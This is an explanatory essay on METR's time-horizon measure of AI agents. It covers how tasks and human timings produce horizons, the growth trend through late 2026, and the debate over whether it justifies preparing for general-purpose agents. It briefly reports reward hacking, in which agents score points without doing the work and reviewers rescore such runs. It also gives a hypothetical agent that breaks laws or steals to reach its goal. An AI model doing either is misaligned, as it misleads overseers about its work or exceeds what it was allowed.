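# Do AI's measured gains on long tasks justify preparing for general-purpose agents?

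## How the length of tasks that AI can complete is measured

The time horizon measures what AI systems can do in terms of human working time. METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in March 2025. Its staff timed skilled people on software tasks, then estimated the task length at which each leading AI model would succeed half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that length at about an hour for the best model of early 2025, and found that the length for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

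The resulting chart was soon used well outside software testing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) lists several examples. The *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in the growth of computer chips. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped guide climate policy. The chart also helped start a campaign for slower AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Company heads have changed strategy because they think AI might one day replace whole departments, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), though the chart measures neither lost jobs nor the chance of an AI takeover.

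People cite a set of software tests as evidence for the much broader conclusion that agents able to do most computer work are on the way and that society should prepare for them. How far the tests support this conclusion depends first on what they measure.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop. The model chooses an action, and a program called a scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A general-purpose agent would be able to do most kinds of computer-based work, over days or weeks, with little supervision.

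Preparing for such agents can mean several things, which differ considerably in cost. Governments and outside evaluators can regularly test new models and track what agents do in use. Legislatures can write rules, from requiring tests before release to limiting the pace of development. Developers and their customers can build safeguards, such as restricting the files and accounts an agent can reach or requiring a person's approval before it spends money. Kwa and colleagues point out that many leading developers have promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities. Governments and employers can also help workers whose tasks agents take over, with retraining or income support. Justifying a halt to development may require a much stronger forecast than justifying more monitoring.

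### Why length?

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, then improve until they solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation. METR researcher David Rein explained on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that anyone who wanted to describe many years of progress therefore had to compare an easy benchmark from 2017 with a hard one from 2025 and judge the gap by eye. METR wanted a single scale for the whole period.

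It was also unclear what kind of difficulty that axis should measure. Models could answer mathematical olympiad questions that almost no one can solve, but failed at errands only a little harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how few people can solve a problem misses this weakness. Rein hoped that the time a task takes people who already have the expertise would capture it better, since longer tasks tend to need more actions. He described this as a rather "mushy" intuition.

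Researchers had considered time as a unit before Kwa and colleagues used it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might transform society linked the computing power needed for training to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks the AI would have to perform. Richard Ngo later proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI) by time. He defines a one-month AGI as one that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time (167 hours) to spend on the task. Kwa and colleagues added measurements of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and summarized them as a number.

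### The tasks

The original collection had 170 tasks, from three suites.

METR wrote 66 of the tasks specifically for this measurement and named the set SWAA, for software atomic actions. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking a file, completing a word of code or doing a small sum. Older models fail all the longer tasks, so without SWAA, GPT-2 and GPT-3, the first models on the chart, would have no measurable horizon. METR wrote these tasks before seeing any AI attempts, to avoid biasing the set.

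Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a larger METR benchmark of work in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They range in length from one minute to around thirty hours. Each has written instructions, usually some starting files, and a scoring program. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. In one of them, the table of numbers a language model uses to represent words has been scrambled, and the task is to recover as much of the model's performance as possible.

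These five tasks, all from the paper, give an idea of the range:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer) |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
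| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors |

Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks begin to resemble the easiest real step of a software project at about ten minutes, but do not become something a client might pay for as a project in itself until around an hour.

All 170 tasks are checkable, meaning a program can score the result automatically. This is one reason for the concentration on software. As Rein remarked on AXRP, it is much easier to write code that decides whether a program runs than code that decides whether a short story is any good. He gave two other reasons. The dangers METR worries about most, including AI that speeds up AI research, depend on skill in these fields, and AI developers were concentrating on them anyway. Rein conceded that the developers' focus could make AI look more capable than it is in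 other fields.

### Timing people

A task's length comes from its human baseline, a set of timed attempts by skilled people. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of them graduates of highly ranked universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks on a web page that stopped the timer when they chose an answer, because starting a timer by hand could take longer than answering a two-second question.

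METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it. Many of the failures had little to do with difficulty. People lacked the particular expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying them together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. The effect is moderate, since ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors.

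In RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the task length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR had no usable successful attempt for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the lengths themselves.

### Running the agents

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold. METR gave it zeros on every task outside SWAA, reasoning that GPT-3, a far more capable model, had also scored zero on them. A program scores each attempt, and for most tasks the score is simply a pass or a fail. When the score is a matter of degree, such as how much faster an agent makes a program, METR counts the attempt as a pass only if it meets the human standard for that task.

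Agents sometimes get points from a scoring program without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and human reviewers currently look for suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. One evaluation involves about a thousand runs and usually takes a week or two.

### The formula, with GPT-5 as an example

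At this point there is a long table of passes and fails for each agent, and a human time for each task. METR fits a curve to the table. Let t be the human time in minutes and p the probability that the agent succeeds. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, slightly simplified, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is. On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one whenever the task doubles in length, so the agent's log-odds fall by b with each doubling, while a sets how well the agent does on very short tasks. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, finds the a and b that best fit each agent's recorded passes and fails, giving less weight to each task that has many near-copies in the suite.

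At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The log-odds there are ln 4, or about 1.386, so t = 2^((a − 1.386)/b), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

Most of this method follows item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Ordinarily, statisticians use the answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each person is. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans and estimates only the agent's ability, so that ability is expressed in minutes rather than points on an arbitrary scale. Nguyen and Fithian regard this as the method's key idea and note a precedent in the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability.

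OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR assessed in August 2025, is a dated but convenient example. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes), and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These two lengths are enough to recover the curve. Since log₂(137) is 7.10 and log₂(25) is 4.64, the agent's log-odds of success fell by 1.386 over 2.45 doublings of task length. That makes b about 0.565 and a about 4.01, so each doubling multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by 0.57.

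For an eight-hour task, or 480 minutes, log₂(480) is 8.91, so the log-odds of success are 4.01 − 0.565 × 8.91, or about −1.02. That gives a predicted chance of about 26%. The same calculation gives 66% for a one-hour task. An agent with a horizon of a little over two hours can therefore fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. Its chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

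The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's estimates have wide margins of error. *tdko's shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, reports METR's 95% intervals for GPT-5 as 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. If b stays at 0.565, the chance of success on the eight-hour task is 16% at the low end of the first interval and 38% at the high end. The two horizons also aren't independent evidence. Only a and b can be adjusted, so the curve must have the same shape on both sides of its midpoint. A change in how an agent does on very long tasks can therefore shift its 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges.

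### From single horizons to a trend

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a vertical scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on this scale, and the slope gives the doubling time, the number of months in which the best measured horizon doubles. If each doubling took less time than the one before, growth would be superexponential and the line would bend upwards. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so the method does not guarantee a straight line, and the exponential pattern is a finding about the models METR tested.

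The slope of the trend is also more reliable than any single model's horizon. All the models face the same tasks, so if METR happened to pick tasks that are unusually easy for AI, the horizons would all be too long, but the slope would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues therefore express more confidence in the trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

METR's estimate for GPT-5 changed considerably when METR revised its tests. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and changed the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, up 55% from 138 (which differs from the figure above only by rounding). The new estimate is within the original margin of error. The basic method stayed the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar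 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each task and every attempt scored as a pass or fail.

The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of them. The suite was "nearly saturated" within weeks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and since May METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Tasks of that length are expensive to write and time, and harder tasks more often need a person to judge the result. METR's latest revision, released on November 20, 2026, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these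 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, expressed as the time they take a person. It is most often misread as how long an agent can work by itself. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a piece of code in one go. Running all night doesn't by itself give an agent an eight-hour horizon, and completing many small jobs doesn't lengthen its horizon either. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

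A two-hour horizon applies only to the kinds of task in the suite, not to everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ from it by large factors. Even within software, the AI is compared with someone new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. Regular staff, who know the code, may be much quicker.

The time horizon does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any occupation, since most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks differ from ordinary work. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, little changes in them unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake seldom causes failure. The researchers listed 16 such features of real work and gave each HCAST and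 RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The average "messiness score" was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Economists and managers mostly want to know uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. There is no simple way to convert a time horizon into uplift. METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI takes over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Calculating uplift would also require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job by hand, none of which is recorded in pass/fail results.

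## The case for preparing now

Many of the people who know these limits best still treat the chart as a warning, including Yoshua Bengio, the chart's creators at METR, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works there. So does the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. They differ considerably about dates, but all think very capable agents could arrive soon enough that governments and companies should prepare for them in advance.

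Their argument has four premises, each of which is open to challenge:

| Premise | Examined under |
|---|---|
| The time horizon has grown exponentially for years and will keep growing | *Will the growth continue, slow or speed up?* and *How earlier forecasts have turned out* |
| Even large errors in the measured horizon change the dates only modestly | *Are human completion times a sound yardstick?* and *What a 50% success rate says about dependable work* |
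| Gains on software tasks lead to agents that can do most computer work | *Do gains on checkable software tasks carry over to other work?* and *What happens when AI agents do real jobs* |
| Institutions need longer to prepare than the trend allows | *What governments and companies are doing to prepare* |

### The measured record

The earliest model on METR's chart, from 2019, could manage tasks that take a person about two seconds. The best models in the November 2026 update could manage tasks that take a person about a work week. The table shows these and some of the models in between, with 95% intervals in brackets.

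| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |
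| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | beyond the 16 hours METR could reliably measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | | about a work week |

The figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology news site The Information for the figure in the last row, and gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

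That pace fits the table. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to forty hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 5.3 doublings in at most 21 months, or one every four months or less on average. Growth was slower before that. Over the whole record, from two seconds to forty hours, the horizon doubled about 16 times in under eight years, or roughly once every six months.

The two columns of horizons differ because METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. Most of those it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The revision raised the estimates for recent models and lowered those for old ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 days on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably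 have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks.

Even on the original tasks, though, the horizon doubled every 109 days from 2024 on, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, notes that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the metrics it examined, but cautions that these metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

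METR made a smaller change in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting procedure that discourages extreme results. In February it had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 and a half hours. Two days after the correction, Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. The revised figures for GPT-5 and the other models METR re-tested in January predate the correction.

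The difference between 12 and 14 hours is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model always failed, which left little evidence of the limits of its ability. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

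The November 2026 update dealt with this by adding much longer tasks. But Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the "work week" figure is less certain than the hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came largely from timing people at work. METR also added some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse than people on them.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its measurements of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. An S-shaped curve, which starts exponentially and then levels off, would be worth fitting only if there were some sign of leveling off, and METR had seen none. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the *New York Times*, in the article The Star reprinted, that METR had not expected such a clear trend. Barnes was also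 unsure how long it would last.

### Extending the trend

Kwa and colleagues originally forecast that if the trend lasted another two to four years from March 2025, "generalist autonomous agents" would be able to perform a wide range of week-long tasks. If it lasted until the end of the decade, they wrote, AI systems could carry out month-long projects by themselves, with enormous potential benefits and risks. They warned that their model could be substantially wrong, in part because the recent past might be a better guide than the whole record. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years.

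Anyone can redo the forecast from the latest figures. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months, it will reach H hours in

D × log₂(H / h) months.

A work week is 40 hours, a work month 167 and a work year about 2,000. Going from a week to a month takes log₂(167/40), or about 2.1 doublings. Counting from November 2026 gives these dates:

| Horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
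|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

This calculation assumes that the trend continues. It also gives dates for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's, which is less than a general-purpose agent would need.

The forecast dates also depend on whether a "week" or a "year" counts every hour or only working hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, projects that week-long tasks will come within reach in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. Those dates start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and match a seven-month doubling time if a week means all 168 hours. In working hours, the same calculation gives 2027, 2028 and 2030.

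The AI Futures Project expected much faster progress because growth in its scenario is superexponential. Naam (2026), a critic, summarizes such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* as predicting that by 2027 AI systems will independently complete tasks that take people years. Even the recent pace is too slow for that. The horizon would have to double about every ten weeks to grow from a work week in November 2026 to a work year by the end of 2027.

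Cotra also arrives at an early date, but for different reasons. In March 2026 she guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that agents would need a horizon of a year to do a year's work.

Her reason is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. In a month of work on an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock system. But several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Most projects that take years may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning tasks to the rest.

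Cotra thinks splitting a long project into separate tasks probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that no list of tasks captures, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and could write far more documentation and track tasks far better than any human team would, so she suggests the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects. This matters for the dates in the table because an agent might be able to do a year's work well before its measured horizon reaches a year.

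All these forecasts are about software, while the case for preparing is about computer work in general. Supporters give two reasons for extending the forecasts. First, METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different horizons. Second, AI research is itself largely software work, so agents that excel at software could speed up progress in everything else. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this has already begun.

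### How much errors matter

Critics have found plenty of possible errors in the chart. Supporters can accept many of them and still defend roughly the same dates, because when growth is this fast, a mistake about the starting point changes the dates only slightly.

If the true horizon in November 2026 was four hours instead of forty, making up the tenfold difference would take 3.3 doublings. Every date in the table would be about a year later at the recent pace, or just under two years later at the older one. Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and concluded that a tenfold error would change arrival dates by only around two years.

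The errors that people have tried to measure are smaller than that. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for random error in the human times might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would delay the dates by about two months at the recent pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. If those times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, a delay of about four months at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

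METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Those people would have finished sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and distorting the doubling time itself.

An error in the doubling time affects the forecast far more than an error in the starting point, because it lengthens the whole wait in proportion rather than adding a fixed delay however distant the target. Kwa and colleagues were confident only that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year. Going from a work week to a work year takes 17 months at four doublings a year, but more than five and a half years at one. Someone who accepts everything else in the argument could still reasonably believe either rate.

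The calculation also assumes that the measurements are off by a constant factor. If the real tasks agents can handle are always a tenth as long as their measured horizon, useful agents arrive later but still on a predictable schedule. If the gap keeps widening, the delay grows too. Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the gap is widening, so this assumption is one of the main points in dispute.

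A slowdown would not necessarily remove the need to prepare. The January analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that growth will return to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. Even so, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would bring about four years' progress at the old pace. Horizons would be about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, and the slowdown would not reverse that gain.

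### How long preparation takes

The last premise concerns institutions, which the chart does not measure. foxphilip states it most directly, claiming that no government is prepared for what the trend implies, but does not support it with a study of how long preparation takes. The evidence for this premise has to come from particular cases.

METR specializes in measuring AI and has about 30 staff. It enlarged its task suite at the end of January 2026, but by May 8 the suite could not measure the best model, and the replacement did not arrive until November 20. For more than six months, METR could not reliably measure the time horizons of the leading models. If specialists fall behind like this, a government department that starts later seems unlikely to keep up.

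Bengio has had a similar problem with the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of research on AI's capabilities and risks, which he chairs. He and Carina Prunkl described the problem in Transformer, in an article titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between annual editions, and even if it doubles every seven months, it more than triples.

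Legislation takes longer. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. At the slower pace, with agents' time horizons doubling every seven months, they would grow from a work week to a work year in almost exactly that time. A legislature that waited for agents with week-long horizons before drafting a similar law would bring it into force as year-long horizons arrived, and most of its requirements would apply even later.

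Jacob Steinhardt compares METR's chart with the Keeling Curve. Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958, and the steady rise gave governments a reason to act before the damage was obvious. METR's chart could provide a similar early warning for AI, and its researchers told the *New York Times* that they hope to work out what is happening early enough for policymakers and the public to respond well. But physicists already had a good explanation of how carbon dioxide warms the planet. There is no comparable theory of how a longer time horizon leads to lost jobs or dangerous accidents, so a government that acts on the chart has to take more on trust.

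The need for an early start also depends on the kind of preparation. Developers can add some safeguards quickly. Bengio and Prunkl give examples from 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections because of its improved knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear topics. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after it couldn't rule out that they could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither company had to predict the next three years. New laws, retraining programs and tests made up of month-long tasks take much longer to put in place, so the people responsible have to use a forecast to decide when to begin.

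## The case against planning on the trend

Critics of the chart disagree with one another about where the argument goes wrong. Some accept that AI's abilities are growing quickly but expect society to take decades to put them to use. Others doubt that the length of a task measures its difficulty, in which case extending the line predicts very little. A third group expects the line to keep rising while agents improve much more slowly at real work. Answering one of these objections often leaves the others unanswered. Nathan Witkin's criticism of METR's data, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is a separate objection that belongs with the discussion of human timings.

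### Why a better model might change little at first

The best-known objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform daily life. They do not predict that AI research will stall. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter of the same name, they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should sway anyone for or against their view.

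They divide progress into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products with them, people start using the products, and finally organizations change how they work to take full advantage of them. METR's chart covers only the first stage. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used software as an example. Better models have led to coding agents, and programmers are learning to work with them, but the final stage has not really started. In that stage, companies might write their own software instead of buying it.

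Each stage has its own delays. A model that does well in tests can fail as a product because real conditions differ from test conditions. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

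Improvement is also slower when mistakes do more harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took over two decades because each round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place many jobs for agents somewhere between the two. A botched travel booking isn't dangerous, but customers won't tolerate thousands of them while an agent learns. In addition, much of what an agent would need to know about a particular organization isn't written down.

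Even when a good product exists, people may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. These figures are too old to describe use today, but they show that a count of users can greatly overstate how much people use a product.

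With electricity, the last stage took the longest. Factory owners who just replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that danger depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which a capable system doesn't automatically have. An agent needs access to money, files or machinery before it can do much damage. They expect organizations to grant that access gradually, to systems that have already behaved well in less important jobs. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

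The observations below would count against this account. Most come from the essay or from a 2025 debate between Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* The last comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

| Step in the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A better model doesn't automatically make a useful product | Training on games, code and simulations produces agents that can handle messy real tasks, or a small team builds an agent that can reliably plan a wedding, however slow and expensive it is |
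| People adopt products slowly where mistakes are costly | Adoption in such work is so fast that regulators cannot react in time |
| Capability is not power | AI companies let their own agents lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money |
| Defenders can keep up with attackers | Attackers gain more than defenders as AI improves |
| Society has time to adapt | Within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply |

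A longer time horizon isn't on the list, so supporters can't settle this dispute by pointing to the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to build better versions of themselves. They also think that any mistake would probably be in their overall view rather than in a detail.

Cotra's best reply is that the timing of the first serious consequence matters more than that of the last. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to hand work over to agents, but criminals don't need regulatory approval, and an AI company can use its own agents long before anyone else. Cotra worries most about companies using AI almost entirely to develop better AI. Outsiders might then notice little until extremely capable systems arrived, perhaps within a few years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes that advanced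 AI will spread slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of Cotra's point. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption, so their case on misuse depends on defenders keeping up. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agrees that AI's effect on jobs has looked normal so far, but not that its dangers do. That distinction seems reasonable, because slow adoption gives good reason to doubt that mass unemployment will arrive suddenly but little reason to put off work on security.

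### Longer is not the same as harder

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, questions whether the time an achievement takes measures its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics behind digital communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail the Northwest Passage. The essay asks whether this means Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

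There is no sensible way to compare the difficulty of shoveling a canal across Mexico alone with that of persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. The first would take enormous physical effort, while the second would take influence over another person. A scale of hours leaves out most of what makes each task difficult.

People don't usually describe one another by time horizon either. Isaac Newton and James Watt were extraordinarily productive, but no one explains this by their time horizons. The essay's author thinks a measure of agency should help explain how people differ, since people are the only capable agents anyone has had long to study. Deborah Raji, who studies the evaluation of AI systems, also objects that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer.

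The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the figures on the chart are arbitrary. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. Someone could probably assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. Its horizon would then depend on who chose the tasks. Songs are just as hard to place on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years.

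Marcus and Davis praise METR's tasks and the caution of its technical paper. They object that METR dropped the paper's qualifications in its blog and social media posts, and that other people exaggerated the result further.

METR's own results partly support the objection. GPT-5 reliably completed some tasks of around two hours but always failed others of similar length, so length does not completely capture difficulty.

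Equal steps up the chart may not represent equal gains in ability either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this criticism to every common scale of AI progress. Suppose a rival's chance of beating you in a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73%, then to 88%. Those are equal steps in log-odds, the units METR uses to fit its curves, but they don't show that your rival gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The post also suggests that a shared flaw in measurement may explain why METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both began rising faster in 2024. If so, the two measures don't confirm each other, though supporters tend to assume they do.

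The best reply is that a measure can predict well without a good theory behind it. One commenter on the LessWrong essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular improvement in language models' text prediction as developers make them larger and train them on more data. No one had proved from first principles that better text prediction would come with improvement in so many other skills, but it did. Another commenter argued that a measure could fail for Newton and still work for AI, because the two have different weaknesses. Working memory predicts much about people's abilities, but it might predict almost nothing about the abilities of aliens who all had vast amounts of it.

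The essay accepts that strange measures sometimes work, but doubts that this one can be extended far enough, and compares the attempt to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. The success of other strange measures justifies using the trend to forecast the next few points on METR's chart. It gives much less support to forecasts of general-purpose agents. Researchers could check the link between text prediction and other skills as models grew, but nobody has yet been able to check what other skills come with a time horizon of a month or a year.

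Someone can doubt the chart and still think dangerous AI may be close. The essay's author fears that AI could one day kill everyone, but objects that the chart has made people too confident about when. If the chart is unreliable, it isn't good evidence that dangerous AI is either near or far away.

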